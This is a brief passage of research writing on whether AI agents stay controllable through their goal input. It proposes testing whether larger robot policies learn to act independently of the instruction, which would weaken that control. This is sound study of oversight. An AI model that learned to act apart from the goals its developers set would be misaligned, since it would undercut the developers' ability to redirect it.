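The scaling objection is also weaker for safety than for performance, because being able to change an agent's goal is useful even if it doesn't improve performance. Developers might accept a small loss of performance to get this control, particularly if customers or regulators require it.

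However, a larger network could learn more ways to act without using its goal input. Researchers could test this by training robot policies of several sizes on the same data, then moving the requested object and blocking each pathway from the instruction to the arm. If the larger policies depended less on the goal input, making the network larger would be weakening the control that the design was meant to provide.
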